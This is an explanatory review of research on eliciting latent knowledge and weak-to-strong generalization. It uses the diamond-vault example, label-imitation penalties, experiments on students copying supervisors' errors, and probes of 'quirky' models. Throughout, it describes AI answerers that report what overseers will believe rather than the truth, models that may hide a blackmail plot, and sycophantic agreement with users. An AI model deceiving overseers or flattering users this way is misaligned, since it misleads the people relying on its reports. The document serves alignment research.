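A main head that predicts the simple process doesn't fit the larger set, so the best candidate answers honestly. Its lead is at most 1,000 bits, though, and Christiano called the assumptions behind the comparison "somewhat-heroic". If the careful process makes predictable mistakes of its own, a head that predicts that process, including its mistakes, fits better than the honest one. At about 8 bits per mistake, about 125 mistakes would erase a 1,000-bit lead.

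Christiano soon found a harder case, in which the AI and the labeler describe the world in different terms. The honest head then has to include a translation between the two. The translation takes bits to specify, and to save at least that many, it has to help predict how the labeler sees the world. But if people learned to see the world by looking for simple descriptions that fit their experience, a plain preference for simplicity might predict the labeler's view just as well. The translation would then use more bits than it saved. He wasn't confident in this argument, but thought it pointed to a real problem.

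### What each mechanism costs to compute

The comparison changes if training penalizes running time. In the Game of Life example, an honest answerer must check every cell in a pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The labeler-predictor only has to match counts to the behavior of known objects. That work grows more slowly, so imitation can be faster for large enough patterns.

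Imitating the labeler might take more computation than translation if some questions require very hard inferences, whose results an honest answerer can look up in the predictor. Suppose translation takes a trillion operations per question and imitation usually takes a billion, but on one question in 500, working out the answer from the video takes a thousand trillion. Imitation then averages about two trillion operations per question, twice as many as translation.

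This advantage requires a training set with enough hard problems that the predictor has solved. The predictor might fail to decrypt an encrypted message, for example, and then there would be nothing to reuse. The labels on these problems must also be correct. If the labeler couldn't solve a problem from the video, imitating her wouldn't require solving it either, so the labels would have to come from someone who knew the answer some other way, such as the person who staged the theft.

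Even then, an honest answerer may not be the fastest option. An answerer that imitates the labeler on ordinary questions and uses honest translation only on the hard ones would average about three billion operations, less than 1/300 of what honest translation on every question would take. Christiano and colleagues would still count it as progress if the fastest answerer used honest translation anywhere. They suggest having people, assisted by AI, search for the techniques that do best under the penalty. If honest translation is among them, people could keep it and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, but less likely than not, that they could improve the penalties enough to make a typical dishonest answerer rely on honest translation internally.

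Hubinger was more skeptical in 2022. Engineers would have to combine a speed penalty with a preference for short descriptions, so a long enough honest translation could lose on length no matter how much time it saved.

A speed penalty may also remove the simulated labeler without removing her mistakes. Christiano expected his speed-optimized extractor to hard-code facts about how people answer. Such an extractor could be small and contain no simulation, yet still answer "yes" to the photograph. It could store many more of these facts under a penalty on running time than under one on circuit size, because every stored rule adds to circuit size.

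### Reading the predictor's variables early

The penalty that Christiano and colleagues proposed for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation has two parts. For each question, it is

operations to compute every predictor variable that the answerer reads + operations the answerer performs itself

Without the second term, an answerer could read only the predictor's starting inputs and repeat all the later work at no charge.

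This penalty fails against the robber who hacks the camera perfectly before he steals the diamond, because an answerer can stop as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the answerer may learn it. The larger the predictor, the more computation the answerer saves by stopping early, so even a long search can be worthwhile. It can be enough to establish that the owner is unlikely to feel certain the diamond is gone, which doesn't require simulating her in detail.

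Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed several variations. One was to penalize an answerer for reading more variables. This has the same weakness, because predicting what the owner will believe may take far fewer variables than determining what is true. Another was to let the answerer read only a fixed set of variables for each question. That fails if the predictor stores facts in the order it works them out, since nobody can say in advance where a given fact will be. Engineers could instead train many answerers on random selections of variables, hoping that some selections would be enough to answer honestly but not to predict the labeler. Such selections may almost never occur if predicting her takes far fewer variables than answering honestly.

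### Looking for signs of imitation

Engineers might also try to detect imitation directly. Some entrants proposed training a second model to predict people's behavior from the answerer's internal activations, and penalizing the answerer if the second model did well. The center's counterexample is a labeler-predictor whose internals are scrambled so that they don't help the second model. If imitation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled version is still simpler than an honest answerer. The test would also miss a hard-coded circuit, which contains no model of a person.

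Another proposal is to penalize abrupt changes in the answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber takes one second to put up a false screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. An honest answerer treats the ninth and tenth thefts alike, while a labeler-predictor switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would favor honesty if similar scenes had similar activations in the predictor. But if the predictor describes a scene in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the description while greatly changing the scene. The honest answerer's answers may then be the ones that seem to change abruptly.

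Christiano and colleagues also looked for patterns that imitation would leave across many questions. Suppose that when the robber comes, the vault's system has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. An unusual feature of some plans raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent, but the labeler doesn't know that the feature matters. Under those plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. An honest answerer reports tampering in 49 percent of cases and a successful defense in 1 percent, and the two reports are independent. The labeler still considers the two explanations equally likely, so a labeler-predictor reports each in about 25 percent of cases and both together in well under 1 percent. If its two reports were independent, it would make both in about 6 percent of cases. This strong negative correlation comes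 from the labeler's way of explaining what she sees, and engineers could penalize it.

A dishonest answerer could adjust its answers to hide the correlation, but it would need to know where the labeler's expectations were wrong. Running the full predictor on many scenes to find out would be slow. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that an intermediate model only twice the size of the labeler's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the labeler's model, running the intermediate model many times could still take much less computation than honest translation.

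### Which mechanism each preference favors

| Preference | Mechanism it tends to favor | What would favor honesty instead |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | Labeler-predictor, especially if the world model already contains people | A translation shorter than a prediction of the labeler |
| Little running time | Hard-coded circuit, or a labeler-predictor if stored rules can't cover the questions | Many hard problems that the predictor has already solved, with correct labels |
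| Small circuits | Hard-coded circuit if a few rules are enough, otherwise a labeler-predictor | A simple translation, or training questions that make imitation need a larger circuit |
| Variables computed early | An answerer that stops once the owner's belief is settled | Scenes in which the truth is nearly always settled before the owner's belief |

If the labels contain systematic mistakes, honesty in the last column means at best an honest answerer with exceptions, unless the preference is strong enough to outweigh the better fit. The exceptions also have to be narrow. An answerer with an exception only for photographs still reports honestly when a false picture is sent through the cable, but one with an exception for anything that looks right on camera repeats the labeler's mistake there too.

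## The case that trained networks stop short of copying every mistake

The comparisons so far have mostly been between models that fit their labels about as well as possible. Optimists reply that training may end before a network learns where the labelers go wrong, especially if the network has already learned a great deal from other data. A model trained on millions of documents can already distinguish sound arguments from poor ones, so the labels only need to show which of its abilities the engineers want.

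### Weak supervisors and strong students

A direct test needs a model more capable than its labelers and a separate source of correct answers to check it against. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got both by using a small language model as the labeler. Their procedure had three steps.

1. Take a small model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on correct labels for one task. This extra training is called fine-tuning. The small model then labels new examples, with mistakes.
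2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy measured against correct labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy from the third step. In a side experiment, an old image-recognition network identified 56.6 percent of pictures correctly. A student trained on that network's labels reached 60.7 percent, and the same kind of student trained on correct labels reached 63.7 percent. The first student therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between the old network and the ceiling, or 58 percent, while a perfect copy of the old network would have recovered none.

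The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, often over 50 percent for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size |
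| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10 percent, almost never over 20 percent |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions, which supports the optimists' view, but less of it on chess. Results were worst on the third task, which is the closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for models much more capable than people.

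The experiments also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 70 percent. If a student agrees on 80 percent, then both are wrong on at least 10 percent of the questions, so the student has repeated at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. The students had copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but not all of them.

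Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for a pretrained model to reproduce the errors of another, smaller model, at least with limited data.

They doubt that this would hold for human labelers. A language model learns from human writing, so it gets far more practice predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, than predicting a small language model. The experiments may therefore make copying look less likely than it will be when people supply the labels.

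### What longer training did

Burns and colleagues accept the conclusion of the loss derivation, writing that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their networks moved in that direction. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern rather than memorizing individual labels.

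Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot preferences and about 15 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels. When the researchers instead stopped when the student best matched the supervisor's held-out labels, they lost 10 of the 15 points on the language questions.

A change to the loss worked better. The added term rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, including answers that contradict the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language questions rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The student copied fewer mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The term didn't help much when the supervisor and student were similar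 in size.

The change alters what training minimizes, so it doesn't contradict the argument that the best fit copies the mistakes. It also relies on the student's first guesses being better than the labels. A student that makes the same mistake as the labeler would become more confident in it.

### Why pretraining matters

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether what the student learned in pretraining explains the gains. As students, they used hundreds of snapshots of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, from successive stages of pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt.

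Their theory describes a student whose settings are a point in space, at some distance from the point that represents the truth. The loss on the supervisor's labels pulls the student towards the truth with a strength of at least μ × distance, where μ depends on the problem. The supervisor's systematic errors distort that pull by at most φ. Training is therefore sure to bring the student closer to the truth only while

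distance > φ / μ

If φ is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2. More labels or training steps don't change φ, because it measures the supervisor's error that remains after averaging over all the data. The student improves quickly, then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

The guarantee also applies only to a student that starts near the truth. In the theory, pretraining puts it there. A student that starts from random settings fails to learn a hard enough concept even from correct labels, so it can't surpass the supervisor.

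This fits another result of Burns and colleagues. They fine-tuned students on the text of chatbot replies, without any preferences, before training them to predict which reply people prefer. The share recovered rose by 10 to 20 points, probably because the extra text made the relevant distinctions easier for the students to find.

Other researchers have since recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) label chatbot preferences for a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap on held-out questions. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In five days, for about $18,000, the agents found a method that recovered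 97 percent.

Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of question, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the stronger model agreed. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the stronger model's own prediction, and the student trains on the result instead of the label. This replaces some of the supervisor's predictable mistakes before the student can learn them.

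Wen and colleagues then tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise, and they blamed the stronger model's weak initial leanings on the data. The agents had also worked under favorable conditions. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see a score based on the correct labels, which the vault's owner doesn't have for thefts that fool her. Some agents used the score to try many random starting points and keep the one that happened to score best.

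### A bound on the student's error

Theorists have tried to work out when a student must beat its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks whose answer is a number and measured every difference as an average squared difference. Under certain assumptions, they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

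Both errors are measured against the truth. The more the student fails to fit the labels, the larger its guaranteed gain.

The proof treats each way of answering the questions as a point, and the average squared difference between two of them as the squared distance between the points. The student can reach only some of the points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. In the triangle formed by supervisor, student and truth, the angle at the student is then at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. The squared distance between supervisor and truth is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Rearranging gives the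 bound.

A chair-counting example shows what the bound does and doesn't guarantee. Suppose a supervisor's counts have an average squared error of 0.5, with 0.4 coming from an intricate pattern in fine details of the picture and 0.1 from hidden chairs. The two parts are uncorrelated. The student can compute the true count and may also be able to add any amount of one or both error patterns to it.

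| Mistakes the student can reproduce | Disagreement with supervisor | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden chairs only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A student that can copy all of its supervisor's mistakes does so, and ends up no more accurate than its supervisor. In the middle row, the student is five times as accurate as its supervisor, but all of its remaining error comes from hidden chairs. Its average accuracy would look excellent, but it would still fail on the questions the owner most needs answered.

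The bound assumes a squared loss, a convex set of learnable functions that includes the true one, and a student that finds the exact best fit over all possible questions. The set is convex if engineers freeze most of a network and train only its last layer. If the true function lies slightly outside the set, or the student trains on a finite sample, Charikar and colleagues show that the bound still holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. In their experiments, the gain was close to the disagreement.

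Others have since loosened the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the bound to the log loss that engineers use for question answering, with disagreement measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the set be convex and that the student be able to reach the truth. Their version averages over repeated training runs and has a leftover term:

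student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + leftover

The leftover disappears if the student gives the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Averaging smooths out mistakes a supervisor makes because it learned from an unlucky set of examples, but not mistakes that all the supervisors share. If every supervisor misses hidden chairs, a student that matches their average perfectly can still answer "three".

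Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a student inherits when training simply finds the closest function in its reach:

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the student can reproduce the larger part of the supervisors' error. An engineer who chose labelers by their accuracy couldn't tell the two groups apart.

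Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't show whether a student outperforms its supervisor. They construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. In one, the student's squared error is 1 unit higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 units lower. An engineer who sees a large disagreement between student and supervisor therefore can't conclude that the student is right without some correct labels or an assumption about what the student can represent.

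### Little time and few labels

In the chair table, the student's limits keep some mistakes out of its answers. Stopping training early can have a similar effect on a student without those limits, because the student learns some patterns before others.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze an idealized picture-recognition task. Some pictures contain an easy sign of the right answer, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard sign, such as a tail, and some contain both. The supervisor can use only the easy signs, so it is wrong half the time on pictures with just a tail, but its labels are usually right on pictures with both. A stronger student can learn what a tail means from the pictures with both, and then label the tail-only pictures more accurately than its supervisor.

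Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new pictures while still disagreeing with a substantial share of its training labels. When they kept training until the student fit every label, its error on new pictures rose back to about the supervisor's level.

Bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) support limiting how long the student trains on weak labels and starting with a good supervisor, because the supervisor's quality limits the result. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, the student copies the supervisor's error in the directions it has already learned, while error in the other directions reaches it only in heavily reduced form. Shorter training leaves more directions unlearned, so the student picks up less of the supervisor's error but also learns less of the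 truth.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such gains don't depend entirely on stopping early or on a penalty that holds the student back. Their supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, and the student trains with no penalty until it fits every label exactly. It can still beat its supervisor if it has few enough labels.

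Suppose both models have 1,000 adjustable numbers. If the student sees 1,000 or more independent examples with the supervisor's labels, those labels determine all its numbers, and it becomes an exact copy with a gain of zero. With 600 examples, the labels fix only part of the student, and the simplest solution sets the rest to zero. The student tends to keep what it learned about the directions in which the inputs vary most and to lose more in the directions where they vary little. If the supervisor's noise outweighs the true signal in the low-variation directions, the student outperforms the supervisor.

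How far this helps depends on the inputs. In one family of cases, the student gains whenever the number of labels is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the model's size. In another, it gains only above a critical number of labels, because with fewer it loses too much of the truth. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student never gains. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more features than their supervisors, where a limit on either the number of labels or the student's size can filter the error. When neither is limiting, the student copies its supervisor exactly.

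A large study of language models found the same upper limit. Beyond a certain number of supervisor labels, adding more drove the student's advantage over the supervisor towards zero, even when the student was much larger.

Christiano's argument also depended on the number of labels, and he concluded that training ends up favoring copying if engineers keep collecting them. The theories agree, but they show that a student can do better than its supervisor before it ends up copying the supervisor. An engineer could therefore deliberately collect fewer labels or stop training sooner. But the best number of labels depends on the supervisor's noise and on how the truth is spread across the inputs, and an engineer can't learn either from the labels. Limiting labels also does little to prevent a mistake that is easy to learn, because a network may need fewer examples to learn a short rule about pillars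 than to learn the truth.

### Mistakes the student can predict

Most of the supervisors in these experiments made the kinds of mistakes that small models make. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the gains survive systematic mistakes that the student can easily predict. They changed the pattern of errors while holding the number of errors fixed.

In the first test, the researchers used a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's error rate. A student trained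 on these labels was much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, the researchers combined the two by taking a supervisor that the student could reproduce and flipping some of its labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the labeler-predictor does in the example of ten thousand chair questions.

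They also tried putting all the errors on the longest questions, a pattern that any model can detect. The student learned these errors much faster than it learned a small model's natural errors. With random errors, its accuracy on correct labels often kept rising throughout training.

In the most extreme test, each question ended with a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could match every label just by reading that sentence.

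| Supervisor's errors | Share recovered, ordinary training | Share recovered, with the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| A small model's natural errors | About 20 percent | About 80 percent |
| The supervisor's answer stated in the question | 0.2 percent | 4.6 percent |

Nearly all the gains vanished, including most of those from the confidence term. The student was the same, so the difference came from how easily it could predict the label. A model that could predict human labelers as easily as this student could read its supervisor's answer would belong in the second row. No current labeler is that predictable, but a model trained on human writing is probably closer to that row than a student of a small language model is.

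In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) ran a similar comparison on a practical task. Their network reads a message and picks an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a customer's request. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced some of the labels with wrong ones and tested the network on 1,065 unaltered examples. With no labels replaced, it scored 86.9 percent.

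| Labels replaced | Wrong answer used | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Random | −0.2 points |
| 20 percent | Random | −3.4 points |
| 40 percent | Random | −8.7 points |
| 20 percent | Always the most confusable option | −7.4 points |

At the same error rate, consistent errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test examples to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

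These errors are only partly predictable, because the wrong answer was always the same for a given right one, but chance decided which examples got it. On a question with a clear answer, the right option was therefore still the most common label, and the best possible fit would still rank it first. The network lost 7.4 points anyway. Falling short of the lowest loss can thus hurt as well as help, since a network that learns from a limited number of examples, some of them mislabeled, may pick up errors that a perfect fit to the labelers would not make.

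A second language model, from a different family, disagreed with the test labels on 3.5 percent of the examples. When the task was to choose among named options, 16 of the 33 disagreements involved the confusable option. Real labeling errors on this task therefore seem to fall between random slips and consistent confusion. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5 percent error rate would lower the network's accuracy by 0.1 points if the errors were random and by 1.3 points if they were consistent.

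A wrong label does more harm when the model is already inclined to make the same mistake, because it reinforces that mistake, while random slips do not. *SIMIT* (2026) separates how often labels are wrong overall from how often they are wrong on the questions the model already gets wrong. In one experiment in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a network learned to handle numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained on its own answers for longer and longer numbers. Labels it had produced led to worse results than partly randomized labels of similar accuracy, from which it recovered well.

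### Flattery and slant

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training corrects some errors and keeps others. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If the truth is the simplest pattern that explains most of the labels, training settles on it and ignores scattered errors. But some errors follow a simple rule that accounts for a lot of the loss, and the network learns that rule too. The paper's main example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong.

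They tested two such rules. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on political answers written with a progressive or conservative slant. When instructed to be unbiased, the model treated opposite sides of an issue evenly 82 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 50 percent of the time after. The model could already answer evenly, as the optimists' case assumes, but it still picked up the slant.

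In the second experiment, a model checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition. It earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, so flattering the user earned about as many points as correcting them. The model accepted about 47 percent of wrong answers before training and 48 percent afterwards. It already made this mistake before training, and the flawed rewards gave it little incentive to stop.

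Harris and colleagues then added a description of the evaluator to each training example. The description gave the evaluator's susceptibility to flattery for addition and the slant of the target answer for politics. After training, they told the model that the evaluator was strict or unbiased, a description it had never seen in training. The model accepted 22 percent of wrong sums on average and treated opposite sides evenly 65 percent of the time. Six of the nine runs on sums responded strongly to the description, and the other three remained about as sycophantic as before.

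The method works like attaching the labeler's name to each question, so a model can learn to reproduce a mistake only for the labelers who make it. But the engineers must be able to describe the flaw, and they can't write "this labeler doesn't notice hidden chairs" if they don't notice hidden chairs either.

### The truth that remains inside

A network that answers wrongly may still compute the right answer on the way. If so, engineers might recover it from the network's activations.

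Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. On a selection of language questions, they used correct labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Such a probe was 72 percent accurate on the original model and 78 percent accurate on a model first fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels. A model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels reached 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

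Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested the idea on models deliberately trained to make systematic mistakes. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the name "Alice" appeared in the question and followed a consistent wrong rule if "Bob" appeared. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob.

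They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions only and tested them on Bob's hard questions. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 50 percent. On Bob's hard questions, the models' own answers scored 59 percent and the best probe scored 72 percent. The models scored 80 percent on Alice's hard questions, which is roughly the best a probe could be expected to do on Bob's. The best probe therefore recovered more than half of the gap between 59 and 80 percent.

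The best probe scored 91 percent on science questions but only 54 percent on one of the arithmetic sets, barely better than guessing. Probes worked best on the middle layers, and in later layers they sometimes reproduced the model's wrong output instead of the truth. Mallen and Belrose also trained a detector on the activations from Alice's easy questions to flag unusual activations. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 94 percent, though its training included no examples of Bob's.

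They also tried ten million random directions in activation space, which bears on how long an honest answerer's description has to be. They found that it takes only a few bits to single out a direction that tracks the truth with a score of at least 75 percent, even when the model is answering as Bob, whereas the honest answerer in Christiano's illustration took 10,000 bits. But the quirky models answered only true-or-false questions about matters people understand, so they needed a much shorter translation than one that covers everything a person might ask about a vault.

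The fine-tuning taught each model to answer truthfully for Alice and wrongly for Bob, so it always rewarded the model for keeping the truth available. If a question answerer's labelers all miss hidden chairs, its labels on those scenes give it no such reward. It would keep the true count only if something else, such as predicting the next frames of the video, still required it. The probes also needed labels, and Mallen and Belrose trained the best ones on easy questions whose correct answers they knew. A probe trained on the labelers' mistakes could learn those mistakes just as the model did.

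## The case for removing the mistakes from the labels

The labeler-predictor fits the labels better than the honest answerer only because some labels are predictably wrong. Correcting those labels would remove its advantage, but no labeling process is perfect. In 2021 Christiano proposed a weaker standard, hoping to produce labels that "aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify".

### Mistakes the model can't predict

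When a chair stands behind the pillar, the label is "three". Whether that label favors copying depends on what the model can work out.

| What the model can work out | Honest answerer | Labeler-predictor | Better fit to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the chair nor the mistake | Three | Three | Neither |
| The chair, but not that the labeler will miss it | Four | Four | Neither |
| Both | Four | Three | Labeler-predictor |

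If the model knows about the chair but can't tell that the labeler will miss it, the wrong label raises both answerers' losses equally, as a random slip would. Copying lowers the loss only when the model knows the truth and can also predict the mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call such a mistake learnable. A mistake is learnable if

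most probable label, given I ≠ most probable truth, given I

where I is everything the model observes. A mistake that 30 percent of labelers make isn't learnable in this sense, because the most probable label is still correct. That is good enough if training only counts how many labels the model matches, but the log loss still rewards copying such mistakes, so engineers who use it have to meet a stricter standard.

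Engineers would also have to recheck old labels as their models improve, because labels that are good enough for one model may not be good enough for a successor that has learned more about how people overlook things. But the model could have predicted all the mistakes that matter, so it has the information needed to point them out. Christiano considered this an important advantage, because engineers could use the model to check its own training data.

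### Letting the labeler decline to judge

His simplest method is to stop collecting a label for every question. The model produces two answers, and the pair goes into the training set only if a labeler is confident that one is better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this comparison rule, which penalizes only unambiguously worse answers.

The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. If the diamond stays in the vault, an answerer that gave this a 10 percent chance isn't unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90 percent. Christiano and colleagues would have the predictor generate many specific futures and ask about each one. In any one future the diamond is either there or not, so a labeler can judge the answer. The share of "yes" answers then gives the probability.

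Christiano and colleagues propose training an AI critic to show a labeler who is confident but wrong how she might be mistaken. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can already predict events, people's judgments and the truth. The critic only has to make her unsure enough to decline to label the question, not convince her of the right answer.

Suppose the critic mentions the pillar in all 100 hidden-chair scenes, and labelers decline to judge 95 of them. The honest answerer then loses 5 comparisons in 10,000 instead of 100. The critic may also raise doubts about pillars with nothing behind them, which uses up data but doesn't favor either answerer. Five errors in 10,000 is still far above the target Christiano and colleagues discuss, about one in a billion. They think people could reach that rate on questions where people are sure of the answer, especially with a critic's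 help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists as an open question whether training would improve if each rater's judgment counted in proportion to her confidence. That would reduce the influence of labels that raters are unsure of, but a confident mistake would still count fully.

When labelers decline to judge a question, neither answerer gains an advantage from it. The training set then contains no evidence about hidden chairs, so something else in training has to determine which answerer emerges.

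### Questions that catch the labeler out

Christiano also wanted data that would penalize the labeler-predictor, and his pair of labeling processes, one simple and one careful, can supply it. Engineers would add questions on which the careful process has revealed a mistake in the simple one's label, perhaps one for every ten questions on which they trust the simple process. Some of the added questions could be hypothetical. If engineers worry that the question answerer will hide a blackmail plot, they can have a model generate scenes that include blackmail and label those scenes with extra care.

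These questions penalize a model that predicts the simple process. In Christiano's illustration, that model is 9,000 bits shorter than the honest answerer. If both models assign 99 percent probability to their chosen answers, each exposed mistake adds about 6.6 bits to the predictor's loss, so about 1,360 mistakes would offset its advantage in length. But a model that predicts the careful process matches all the new labels and, at 2,000 bits, is still 8,000 bits shorter than the honest answerer. Christiano therefore combined this data with his two-headed scheme.

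The model can also help find mistakes. If it already answers many kinds of questions, labelers can ask it why a label might be wrong, and it might reply that earlier footage shows someone carrying a chair behind the pillar. They don't need to have noticed this themselves, as long as they find the explanation plausible. A labeler-predictor would report no hidden chair, because the labeler believes there isn't one. Another model might invent complicated stories about how people went wrong. Christiano conceded that this training wouldn't penalize such a model if its stories were plausible enough, but it wouldn't favor the model either. The method therefore depends on the rest of training to favor the honest answerer.

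Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to find harmful labels without anyone recognizing them as wrong. Suppose engineers have some held-out scenes on which the honest answerer and the labeler-predictor would disagree. If a handful of labels determines which one training produces, those labels will have an unusually large effect on the answers about these scenes. Influence functions estimate such effects from the gradient of the loss, which shows how each example changes the model's weights. Engineers could then discard the most influential labels or have someone redo them carefully, which takes much less work than checking a billion labels with the same care. This should catch rare mistakes, but mistakes that occur throughout the data won't stand out.

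Learning from fewer examples would help too. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest answerer, engineers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of speeding up learning favor the labeler-predictor. For example, a question answerer that shares weights with the predictor learns faster, but it may be reusing the predictor's model of people.

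Christiano's last precaution was to avoid collecting data when a capable adversary is trying to mislead people. Some other safety proposals are circular because they need the AI to guard against manipulation while it is still learning. His proposal only requires that the model's training data be clean up to the moment someone relies on it.

### When the careful process is wrong

The main objection is that training fits the model to whatever process produced the labels. If engineers replace a careless process with a careful one, the model can learn to predict the careful one, including its remaining mistakes. The engineers can't add examples that expose those mistakes, because they have no better process for finding them.

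Christiano and colleagues work through this objection using the vault example. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone planning a theft considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer watching the clip checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. If the planner supplies the label, an answerer that predicts the observer's conclusion gets it wrong. But an answerer that checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right, even though it still reasons only from what people know. Each improvement in the labels has the same problem, because an answerer of this kind can match the improved labels too.

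| Who labels the clips | Dishonest answerer that still fits | Theft that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An observer | One that predicts the observer | One that exploits a weakness she didn't check |
| The person who planned the theft | One that checks every weakness people could think of | One that exploits a fact about transistors that nobody understands |
| People with AI assistants who do new science | One that uses the best understanding people and assistants can reach | One that exploits something only the predictor has learned |

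Assistants might not close the gap, because training can find patterns more easily than people can discover and explain them. Assistants able to teach people everything the vault's predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues also considered searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But that picture might not contain anything recognizable as a diamond, and people who adopted it would have no way to label the question. These worst-case arguments show that better labels could fail, but not how often they would.

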